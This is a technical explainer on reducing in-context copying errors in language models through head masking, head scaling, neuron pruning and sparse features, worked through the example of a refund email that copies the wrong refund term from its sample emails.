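| Heads chosen by | Recovery, 20 heads | Recovery, 40 heads | Recovery, 80 heads | Right answer in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on all relations | 0.207 | 0.724 | 1.464 | 84.1% |
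| Search on one relation | 0.301 | 0.654 | 1.404 | 78.5% |

With 80 heads turned off, the mixed search reversed the distraction slightly better than the single-relation searches and did much less damage. The mask for capital cities was especially harmful. It lowered the score on the separate test to 72.3%, and the score on one task, naming a star's constellation, from 85.6% to 41.7%. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation can't distinguish heads that copy a distracting capital from heads that help recall the right one. A mixed search favors heads whose removal helps with many relations, and these heads are less likely to store or retrieve particular facts.

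Of the 80 shared heads, 75 also appeared in at least one of the single-relation sets. Removing heads that few searches had selected had almost no effect. Task-specific masks therefore seem to contain a common core of heads plus others specific to the task. Zheng and Shi found the same pattern in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Wording affects the results more than the term "shared" implies. When the researchers trained a mask on one sentence pattern and tested it on another, recovery fell from 1.72 to 0.97 for relations such as "a sparrow is a kind of bird". A shop that trains a mask on its current samples would need to retest it after rewriting them.

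The mask also affected learning from examples. Accuracy on spelling correction and translation stayed at 100%, but only because the test was too easy to reveal much, since it counted the model as right if the correct answer was anywhere in its top ten. In a wider test that included made-up rules, the correct answer still ranked first 31.6% of the time, but it was in the top ten 61.0% of the time, down from 66.9%. The largest loss was on examples with invented labels, which the model can learn only from the prompt.

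### Recovery above 1

A recovery of 1.464 means that, with the heads off, the right answer leads by more than it did before the distraction was added. This over-recovery can be harmless or harmful, depending on its cause.

The capital-city results of Niu and colleagues show both possibilities. Recovery was about 1.8, and the right answer's final lead was 13.2, compared with the normal 10.8. About 1.6 of the extra 2.4 appeared only when the distracting sentence was present. The sentence still helped the model by showing what kind of answer to give but no longer promoted the wrong capital, which is the ideal outcome. The other 0.9 or so appeared even without the sentence, so the mask had changed how the model answers ordinary questions.

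The second kind is risky for the refund email. If the mask generally makes the model less likely to output numbers from the samples, it might also make "5" less likely for a customer who paid by card.

Zheng and Shi also ran a gentler test. Instead of setting the heads to zero, they replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the distraction. This reversed 60.4% of the distraction's effect over 100 prompts. Part of the result from setting the heads to zero may therefore come from removing their normal functions. But the comparison isn't exact, because the gentler test changed the heads only at the last token, while setting them to zero changed them throughout the prompt.

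Both answers in these tests also had to be a single token. The choice between "5" and "14" meets that requirement, but the order number takes several tokens and an apology takes many. Improving the logit difference at one position doesn't guarantee a better email. Zheng and Shi also measured only logits and didn't count how many wrong answers became right.

### Heads that favor the prompt over memory

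In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried a related approach on prompts that contradict facts a model learned in training, such as "The capital of France is Rome" followed by a question about France's capital. They distinguished memory heads, which promote "Paris", from context heads, which promote "Rome".

To score a head, they saved its output on a version of the prompt with "Rome" replaced by an unknown-word marker. They then ran the original prompt with that output swapped in and all other heads frozen. The more this reduced the lead of "Rome" over "Paris", the more the head's original output had pushed the model toward the answer in the prompt.

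Switching off the strongest context heads raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7% on average over eight models. In GPT-2 XL, it also raised the share for other facts, from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. An instruction to answer from memory did much worse, at least for capitals in this old model, where it lowered the share from 59.2% to 12.5%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context heads may have other functions and leave the effect on general ability for later work.

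These heads are probably the wrong ones to remove for the refund email. The model can answer the question about France correctly from memory, but it has to get the right refund term from the prompt. A head that brings in any information from the prompt could bring in both the "5" from the samples and the "14" from the request.

### Turning a head down

All of these masks switch heads fully off. An engineer can instead multiply a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which weakens the copying but keeps some of the head's other contributions.

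Suppose that without a certain head, "5" has a logit of 1.0 and "14" has 2.0. The head adds 2.4 to "5" and 0.3 to "14", so the model normally writes "5". The table shows what happens at different factors:

| Factor | "5" | "14" | Chance of "5" if these are the only choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 2.30 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 2.15 | 51% |
| 0.4 | 1.96 | 2.12 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 1.48 | 2.06 | 36% |
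| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 27% |

The order changes at the factor where the two logits are equal:

factor = (right answer's lead without the head) / (head's boost to the copied answer − its boost to the right answer) = 1.0 / (2.4 − 0.3) ≈ 0.48

Any factor below this threshold makes "14" the top choice. Like contrastive decoding, weakening these heads fails if "5" is ahead even without their contribution, and the engineer would then have to look for other heads.

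Partial scaling is most useful when the same head also helps produce something the shop wants, such as the sign-off "Kind regards". Suppose that "Best" leads "Kind" by 0.5 without the head, and that the head boosts "Kind" by 2.0 relative to "Best". "Kind" then stays ahead as long as the scaling factor is above 0.25. A factor of 0.4 corrects the refund term and keeps the sign-off, whereas switching the head off would also change the sign-off to "Best regards".

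The correction at 0.4 is narrow, though, and the best factor varies between drafts because the logits do. An engineer would have to try several factors on a test set and compare the errors each one corrects with those it causes. The on-off results above don't show which factor is best, and a head that ranks high when removed may not be the best one to weaken.

### Copy suppression and compensation in later layers

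The arithmetic above assumes that everything else in the model stays the same, but later layers may undo part of the change.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 Small that lower the score of a token if earlier layers already predict it and it has appeared in the prompt. This reduces copying, and the effect is larger when earlier layers predict the token more strongly. If an engineer weakens an earlier copying head, the prediction becomes weaker and the two heads suppress it less.

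Suppose the logit of 1.0 for "5" already includes −0.8 from such a head. A factor of 0.4 directly lowers the logit of "5" from 3.40 to 1.96, just below the 2.12 for "14". If the suppression then weakens from 0.8 to 0.4, the logit of "5" rises to 2.36, which is above that of "14" again, so the engineer would need a lower factor than the formula suggests.

The two suppression heads also back each other up. The second has less to suppress when the first has already lowered a token's score, and it often takes over when researchers switch off the first. According to *Copy Suppression*, this interaction can explain up to half of the first head's indirect effect. The paper also finds copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, in a weaker form, in the Pythia models.

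An alternative to weakening the copying heads is to strengthen the suppression head. Multiplying its output by 1.5 would subtract 1.2 from "5" instead of 0.8 and lower it to 3.0, which isn't enough to put "14" ahead. A factor of about 2.4 would be enough if "14" stayed the same, but "14" is also in the prompt, so the head may lower it too. The order number would be at even greater risk, because the model predicts it confidently and has to copy it exactly. The second suppression head would probably also suppress less as the first suppressed more. Strengthening the head is therefore harder to limit to particular errors than using a mask trained on them.

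### From distracting sentences to sample emails

A one-sentence distraction makes a clean experiment because researchers can add or remove a single fact, compare two answers at one position, and show that particular heads cause the difference. Three sample emails differ from such a sentence in ways that could change which heads cause the copying.

The biggest difference is the source of the right answer. In the entrainment experiments, the model has usually learned the answer in training, so a mask that makes it ignore the added sentence will do well. But the refund term, the order number and the customer's name are in the prompt. A mask could get an excellent recovery score on capital cities and still prevent the model from using the details in the request.

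The samples also contain things the model should use, such as the shop's layout and tone. Liu and Chu trained their masks to prefer the answer the model gives without the added sentence. If an engineer did the same with the refund prompt, the preferred answer would be an email written without the samples, and the search would treat the layout and tone as distractions.

Another difference is that all three samples support the same wrong term. The wrong labels in Halawi and colleagues' experiments are closer to this situation, and switching off the five heads closed less than half of the gap in those experiments.

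An engineer with access to the weights could still use the search by changing the training data and the loss. The prompts would contain the real samples and many different requests, including some card payments for which "5" is right. Where the refund term in the request differs from the one in the samples, the loss would reward the request's term over the samples' term. Everywhere else in the email, a penalty would discourage any change from the unmodified model's predictions with the samples still in the prompt. This penalty would protect the layout, the order number and the card payments, which Niu and colleagues did not have to consider. Including other fields that the model sometimes copies wrongly, such as names and product faults, should also make the search less likely to remove heads that only help with refund terms.

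## Pruning neurons linked to copying

Attention heads bring the "5" from the samples into the draft, and neurons then process it. An engineer can therefore remove neurons instead of heads. This allows a much finer choice, because Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons but only 1,024 attention heads. Pruning a neuron means permanently setting its weights to zero, so the pruned model needs no special software and runs at its normal speed.

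### Scoring neurons with integrated gradients

Ali and colleagues look for neurons that push a model toward the examples' answers. They find these "copying neurons" with a single artificial task, then test the pruned model on other tasks:

1. They write 400 vowel-counting prompts with two examples each, such as "dolphin → 2, beautiful → 5, octopus →", where the right answer is 3.
2. They set aside 300 prompts for scoring. Where the model wrongly gives an example's answer, they score each neuron by its effect on the gap between the examples' answers and the right one.
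3. They rescale each neuron's scores to run from 0 to 1 and average them over the prompts.
4. In one layer at a time, they zero the highest-scoring 1% of neurons, then 2%, and so on up to 10%. They measure each version's accuracy on the other 100 prompts.
5. They keep the layer and percentage that worked best and use that pruned model for every other task.

In Llama 3.1 8B, 10% of one layer is about 1,430 neurons, or 0.3% of the total.

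The scoring method, integrated gradients, is a common way to explain a model's output. A gradient is a slope, in this case how fast the output changes when a neuron's value changes slightly. The slope at the normal value can be misleading, because an important neuron's effect may already have leveled off there. Integrated gradients therefore average the slope along a path from zero to the normal value:

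score = Σᵢ *w* ∫₀¹ ∂|P(yᵢ | α*w*) − P(ŷ | α*w*)| / ∂*w* dα

Here *w* is the neuron's normal value, yᵢ is the answer in example *i*, and ŷ is the right answer. The factor α scales the neuron from off (0) to fully on (1). Ali and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.

If only one neuron changes, the integral equals the size of the gap with the neuron on minus the size of the gap with it off. Measuring this difference directly would take a separate run for each of the 458,752 neurons on every prompt. Gradients are faster because one calculation covers many neurons. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) scored all of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons in a similar way in 4.7 seconds per prompt.

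### What the absolute value does to the sign

The vertical bars in the formula take the absolute value of each gap, so the score measures whether a neuron widens the gap, whichever answer is ahead. This can give a neuron the wrong sign. The table shows four invented neurons for the octopus prompt, where the model wrongly answers 2. Each probability is given with the neuron off and then on, and the scores are in percentage points:

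| Neuron | "2" (copied) | "5" (other example) | "3" (right) | Score without absolute values | Score with absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the copied answer | 40% → 50% | 5% → 5% | 30% → 30% | +10 | +10 |
| Raises the other example's answer | 40% → 40% | 5% → 15% | 30% → 30% | +10 | −10 |
| Raises the right answer | 40% → 40% | 5% → 5% | 30% → 38% | −16 | 0 |
| Causes the error by itself | 25% → 45% | 5% → 5% | 40% → 35% | +30 | −10 |

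Without absolute values, the neuron that causes the error gets the highest score and the helpful neuron gets the lowest, but taking absolute values ranks the helpful neuron above the one that causes the error. The two versions agree when the example's answer is ahead of the right one both with and without the neuron, as it is for "2" in the first row.

The rescaling can also hide a score's sign. The published formula sets each neuron's lowest score over all the prompts to 0 and its highest to 1. After rescaling, a neuron with scores of −3, −1 and −1 averages 0.67, while one with scores of 10, 20 and 30 averages only 0.5. A high rank therefore doesn't prove that a neuron promotes copying.

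Some neurons are active during copying but reduce it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies entropy neurons, which change how widely a model spreads its probabilities but have little effect on the order of the tokens. In GPT-2 Small, switching off a strong induction head made one of these neurons much less active, so the head normally helps to turn it on. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested entropy neurons on prompts with a false statement, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Setting 12 of them to their average value in Phi-1.5, a small model, increased copying. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory, 2.5% changed to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the figure for entropy neurons was 6.2%. These effects are small, but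 pruning such neurons would make the refund email slightly worse.

The case for Ali and colleagues' method therefore rests on its results, since the fourth and fifth steps keep only a setting that improves accuracy. They also tested parts of the scoring on a letter-capitalization task with one example in the prompt. OPT-350M, a small open model, got 24% right without pruning and 51% with the full method. Accuracy was 37% without the rescaling, 30% when they scored neurons by their effect on the model's top answer instead of on the gap, and 23% with random pruning. Using the gap and the rescaling both improved accuracy, even though the rescaling can hide signs. Ali and colleagues did not test the formula without absolute values.

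The choice of layer is another reason to doubt the name "copying neurons". In five of the ten smaller models with a reported best layer to prune, that layer was the first. Two of the five are Mamba models, which have no attention heads. In the attention-based models, neurons in the first layer can't be strengthening an induction head's output, because induction needs attention heads in at least two layers. They may instead change how the model represents the words that later heads match and copy.

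### Gains by model size

In Ali and colleagues' tables for GPT-2, Bloom and OPT models, pruning produced the biggest improvement when OPT-1.3B had to convert a letter to lowercase. With two examples in the prompt, pruning raised accuracy from 24% to 83%. Without pruning, a third example raised it to 76%, so adding an example can be a much easier solution.

Factual tasks improved less. With two examples, the same model's accuracy on capitals rose from 38% to 40%, and its accuracy at placing landmarks on continents stayed at 61%. Removing copying can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. The largest drop in these tables was on an extractive task, picking the last letter from a list, where GPT-2 Medium's accuracy fell from 66% to 62% with one example.

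The next table shows average accuracy on four language tasks, one on forming plurals and three on verb forms. Each cell gives the result with one example and then with four. A task description is an instruction such as "Convert verbs from present to gerund form".

| Model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned on vowel counting | Task description | Pruned | Pruned, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
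| GPT-2 Small | 16% / 37% | 14% / 35% | 19% / 41% | 25% / 47% | 27% / 50% |
| Bloom 560M | 35% / 50% | 34% / 50% | 37% / 55% | 42% / 59% | 44% / 60% |
| OPT-1.3B | 21% / 50% | 20% / 50% | Not tested | 24% / 59% | Not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% / 89% | Not tested | 70% / 90% | 73% / 90% | 73% / 90% |

Llama 3 8B gained 5 points from pruning with one example but only 1 point with four, partly because it had fewer errors left to correct. With one example, pruning removed about 16% of its errors, compared with 11% for GPT-2 Small. With four examples, pruning did no better than the task description, which doesn't require access to the weights, so an engineer with a model of this size should try the description first.

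Pruning also helps small models less when the prompt contains more examples. When Ali and colleagues gave Bloom 560M up to 64 examples, the pruned version stayed ahead of the original, but its lead shrank. Training a model to follow instructions made little difference to the benefit. On a slightly different set of tasks, with four examples, pruning raised the ordinary OPT-1.3B from 55% to 62% and the instruction-tuned version from 55% to 64%.

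### Did copying fall?

A model can become more accurate without copying less, so Ali and colleagues also counted copying errors. After pruning, three small models made fewer copying errors and fewer errors overall on tasks involving plurals, one verb form and lowercasing. They also tested Llama 3 8B on counting the objects in a sentence, such as "I have a car, and a toaster." The share of errors due to copying fell from 10% to 4% with one example in the prompt and from 24% to 15% with four.

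Accuracy on this task also rose, so the number of copying errors must have fallen. But even before pruning, 76% of the errors with four examples had other causes, and some of the wrong answers that matched an example's answer probably did so by chance, because the answers are small numbers.

Almost all of these tasks have short answers. The longer answers include currencies such as "CFA Franc (XOF)" and the state where a national park is located. With four examples, pruning raised Bloom 560M's accuracy on national parks from 7% to 20%. ICLEval also has tasks with longer outputs, and the pruned models did slightly better on those too. None of these tests measures copying in a text as long as a refund email. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the method is untested on much larger ones.

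### Random pruning, other scoring tasks and fine-tuning

On antonyms, targeted pruning always gave higher accuracy than random pruning, but the margin varied. In GPT-2 Small with one example, accuracy rose from 6% to 19% after targeted pruning and to 8% after random pruning. In Bloom 560M with four examples, it rose from 73% to 77% after targeted pruning and to 75% after random pruning.

Vowel counting isn't essential for finding useful neurons. Ali and colleagues repeated the search with two other tasks, giving antonyms and naming the language a person speaks. This table shows how many points each search added to average accuracy on the four language tasks with four examples:

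| Model | Vowel counting | Antonyms | A person's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Bloom 560M | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| OPT-1.3B | 9 | 2 | 4 |

All three searches helped, which supports the idea that some of the neurons affect many tasks. Ali and colleagues recommend scoring neurons on a task that has a clear rule and few possible answers and tends to provoke copying. The choice between refund terms meets these conditions, so the shop could use prompts where the samples promise 5 days and the request has another number. It would need to use many different numbers, or the search might only find neurons that favor "5".

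Fine-tuning on vowel counting did not improve accuracy on the language tasks and sometimes slightly lowered it, even though Ali and colleagues tried several learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths. The comparison is still weak, because there is no reason to expect training on vowel counting to make a model better at forming plurals. Fine-tuning on a variety of tasks with mixed examples would be a stronger alternative, but they didn't test it.

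Pruning a well-chosen layer can also improve accuracy for reasons other than reduced copying. In the follow-up study, Ali, Katz and colleagues pruned one layer in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scoring neurons by their effect on the model's top answer. The Llama 2 version's accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 70.5% to 78.1%, while random pruning left it at 70.5%. Its prompts contained no examples, so the gain could not have come from less copying of example answers.

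That study tuned the pruning separately for each task, choosing among hundreds of settings with ten samples. Ten samples allow only 11 possible accuracy scores, so many settings must have tied. The reported gains were measured on separate test questions, but an engineer should use more samples to choose the layer.

### Costs for retrieval and ordinary text

Ali and colleagues found little sign that pruning these neurons impairs useful copying, such as the kind the refund model needs to repeat the order number. On RULER's retrieval tasks, the average score of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 fell only from 98.4% to 98.2%. The loss grew slightly with the length of the prompt, from nothing at 4,000 tokens to half a point at 128,000. On ICLEval, Llama 3 8B improved a little at copying, from 57% to 59% on completing strings and from 87% to 89% on looking up keys.

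The induction heads also seem to keep working after pruning. Using integrated gradients, Ali and colleagues found that the average contribution of Llama 3's top 2% of induction heads to the output rose from 0.162 to 0.171. They suggest that pruning removes a bias toward indiscriminate copying and leaves these heads intact. Task vectors from two pruned models also worked better than those from the unmodified versions, so removing the neurons may help a model identify the task.

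Pruning most clearly harms the prediction of ordinary text. Llama 3 8B's perplexity rose 12%, from 5.18 to 5.82. Perplexity rose by less than 1.5% in the nine other models tested, and by only 0.1% in Llama 2 7B. A 12% rise is large for an intervention that adds 1 point of accuracy with four examples, though Ali and colleagues call the trade-off favorable. They don't separate repeated text from the rest, so some of the increase may come from phrases that the model predicted by copying before pruning.

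The retrieval results also come from Llama 3.1, while the perplexity results come from Llama 3. A shop can't assume that one pruned model would have both the small loss in retrieval and the small changes in other abilities, so it should run all the tests on the version it plans to use. Llama 3 8B's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed by no more than 0.3 points, so they would not have revealed the damage to its predictions.

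To test longer answers, Ali and colleagues compared the original and pruned versions of Llama 2 on half of AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers and preferred the pruned model's 51.5% of the time. Pruning therefore did not noticeably harm the answers overall, but this test doesn't measure copying.

### Repetition neurons

Other research looks for neurons that make a model repeat itself, as when it writes the same sentence over and over. This is a different problem from copying an example's answer, because the refund model could copy the wrong "5 days" just once, without repeating itself.

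Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, had models generate 1,000 texts that fell into loops. For each neuron, they calculated:

score = average activation in the 30 tokens after the repetition starts − average activation in the 30 tokens before it

The neurons with the highest scores are the repetition neurons. A high score means only that a neuron becomes more active, not that it causes the repetition. A neuron that became more active and suppressed repetition would also score highly, so finding out what the neurons do required switching them off.

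Most of their tests used Llama 3.1 8B. They switched off 250 repetition neurons at a time, about 0.05% of the total, in the first, middle or last fifth of the layers. They also switched off the top 3% of induction heads, or 31 heads. The model then did classification tasks much like those of Crosbie and Shutova, labeling items that follow a pattern "Foo" and random ones "Bar". The table shows how much recall changed with ten examples, where recall is the share of patterned items that the model labeled correctly:

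| Task | Middle-layer neurons off | Late-layer neurons off | 3% of heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters (XHXH) | −0.04 | −0.43 | −0.77 |
| A letter repeated at the end (VDDD) | −0.02 | −0.56 | −0.77 |
| Mirrored letters (XBVBX) | −0.07 | −0.68 | −0.75 |
| Fruit and animal | −0.02 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| Vegetable and vehicle | −0.05 | −0.59 | −0.63 |

Removing neurons in the early layers changed recall by less than 0.02, and removing 3% of heads at random lowered it by at most 0.05. Switching off the late neurons and the induction heads together lowered recall by more than 0.9 on three of the five tasks.

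Recall on patterned items exaggerates the damage, because a model that answers "Bar" more often loses recall on one class and gains it on the other. With the 3% of heads off, recall on random items rose by 0.03 to 0.38. Both classes were the same size, so accuracy fell by the average of the two changes, which is still a serious loss of about 19 to 31 points.

Switching off only 1% of the heads had the opposite effect. Recall on patterned letters barely changed, but recall on random letters fell by 0.38 to 0.47, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 23 points. Doan and colleagues describe the effect of removing 1% as modest, which is true only for patterned letters. Counting both classes brings their results closer to those of Crosbie and Shutova, who also found a large loss on letter tasks after removing 1%.

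To measure the effect on repetition itself, Doan and colleagues took 100 texts in which the model had started to loop and switched off components at that point. Removing the late neurons reduced repetition by up to 40%, but the model needs these neurons to recognize patterns. Removing the middle neurons also reduced repetition and reduced recall much less, so the researchers recommend targeting those. Attention heads were harder to use because removing even random ones reduced repetition somewhat, and removing more than the top 3% of induction heads brought some of the repetition back.

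### Translation without repetition neurons

Doan and colleagues then tested the same neurons on translation into English. The next table shows the change in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. All prompts had five examples, and each cell gives the results for Czech, German and Chinese:

| Model | Middle-layer neurons off | Late-layer neurons off |
|---|---|---|
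| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.6 / −0.2 / −0.2 | −4.0 / −3.6 / −8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.5 / +0.4 / +0.4 | −0.5 / −0.6 / +0.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 / −0.2 / −0.5 | +0.3 / +0.3 / −0.8 |

Removing late neurons damaged translation in Llama 3.1 8B, while the other two models did about as well as before. The damage was generally as bad or worse when the prompt had no examples, with a loss of 12 points for Czech, so a loss of in-context learning can't fully explain it. A neuron's position alone doesn't show whether it is safe to remove.

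The translations also don't show that removing middle neurons reduces repetition in ordinary use. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of distinct word pairs fell by 0.003 to 0.005, so the text became, if anything, slightly more repetitive. Most good translations probably contain few repetitive loops to remove.

When the model classified the sentiment of film reviews with five examples in the prompt, pruning the middle neurons raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.889 to 0.896. Pruning the late neurons instead lowered it to 0.857.

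For the refund email, removing middle repetition neurons would probably do little harm, but there is no evidence that it would correct the refund term. Removing these neurons makes more sense if the model apologizes three times in the same email.

### Strengthening neurons that use the context

Earlier work, *IRCAN* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), strengthened neurons that respond to new information in the prompt, rather than pruning them, so that models would use that information. It also used integrated gradients, but with two differences that matter for copying.

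Their path runs from the neuron's activation when the prompt has only the question to its activation when the prompt also has the context. The score therefore covers only the activity that the context adds. They also keep the sign, so a neuron gets a positive score only if this added activity makes the context's answer more likely.

For each prompt, the researchers selected up to 20 of the highest-scoring neurons. They then multiplied the weights of the 1 to 16 neurons that appeared most often in these lists by a number from 2 to 20. In one test, models had to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word from the prompt, such as ending "Long absent, soon" with "returned" instead of "forgotten". Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 24.5% to 56.1%, and Llama 3 8B's from 20.3% to 47.8%. Strengthening or removing random neurons made little difference.

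The results show that a handful of neurons can greatly change how much a model relies on its prompt. But strengthening them also lowered accuracy on school math problems, from 50.7% to 36.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 23.1% to 12.4% for Llama 2 13B. Shi, Jin and colleagues play down these losses when they write that their method rarely affects general ability. The models' averages over six benchmarks fell by less than 3 points, which hides the much larger drops in math.

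Strengthening the same neurons would be risky for the refund email, because the context includes both the request and the samples. Weakening them might remove both the "5" and the "14". The scoring method is more useful. An engineer could keep the request in both runs, add the samples only in the second, and give each neuron a positive score if it raises the lead of "5" over "14" and a negative score if it lowers it, in proportion to the size of the effect. A neuron that helps the model find "14" would then get a negative score and not be pruned.

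This would also give an estimate of how far to turn a neuron down. Suppose its activation is 3 with the samples and 1 without them. Multiplying it by one third would return it to 1 on this prompt, while pruning it would also remove the activity unrelated to the samples. None of these papers tests this combination, and the shop would still have to check that it doesn't lose the layout.

### Sparse features

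A neuron can take part in several functions at once, so even a correct score may lead an engineer to remove something useful. Newer work tries to separate these functions with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained on a model's internal vectors. It approximates each vector *x* as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ fᵢ(*x*) dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, dᵢ is its direction and *b* is a constant vector. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) uses this method to study models that repeat themselves. An engineer can weaken or strengthen a feature without changing the weights by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's vector.

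*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes SpARE, a 2025 method that finds features linked to whether a model relies on its prompt or its memory. Changing those features makes the model favor one or the other, which doesn't help when both "5" and "14" are in the prompt. The paper also reports interventions that can make a model focus on individual tokens in its input, which is closer to what the shop needs.

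Finding the right features may not take much labeled data. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers sparse features in the Qwen models, identifies toxic text by comparing how often each feature appears in toxic and clean examples. Choosing the features with a tenth of the original data kept about 99% of the classification performance. The shop could likewise compare how often each feature appears in drafts with the wrong refund term and drafts with the right one. But a feature that helps detect a copying error may not cause it, so the engineer would have to weaken the feature and check the new drafts.

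*Qwen-Scope* also reports that suppressing repetition features reduces endless loops, but the same features are active when a model restates a user's question or reproduces answer choices. Suppressing them in the refund model could therefore make it worse at repeating necessary details from the customer's request.
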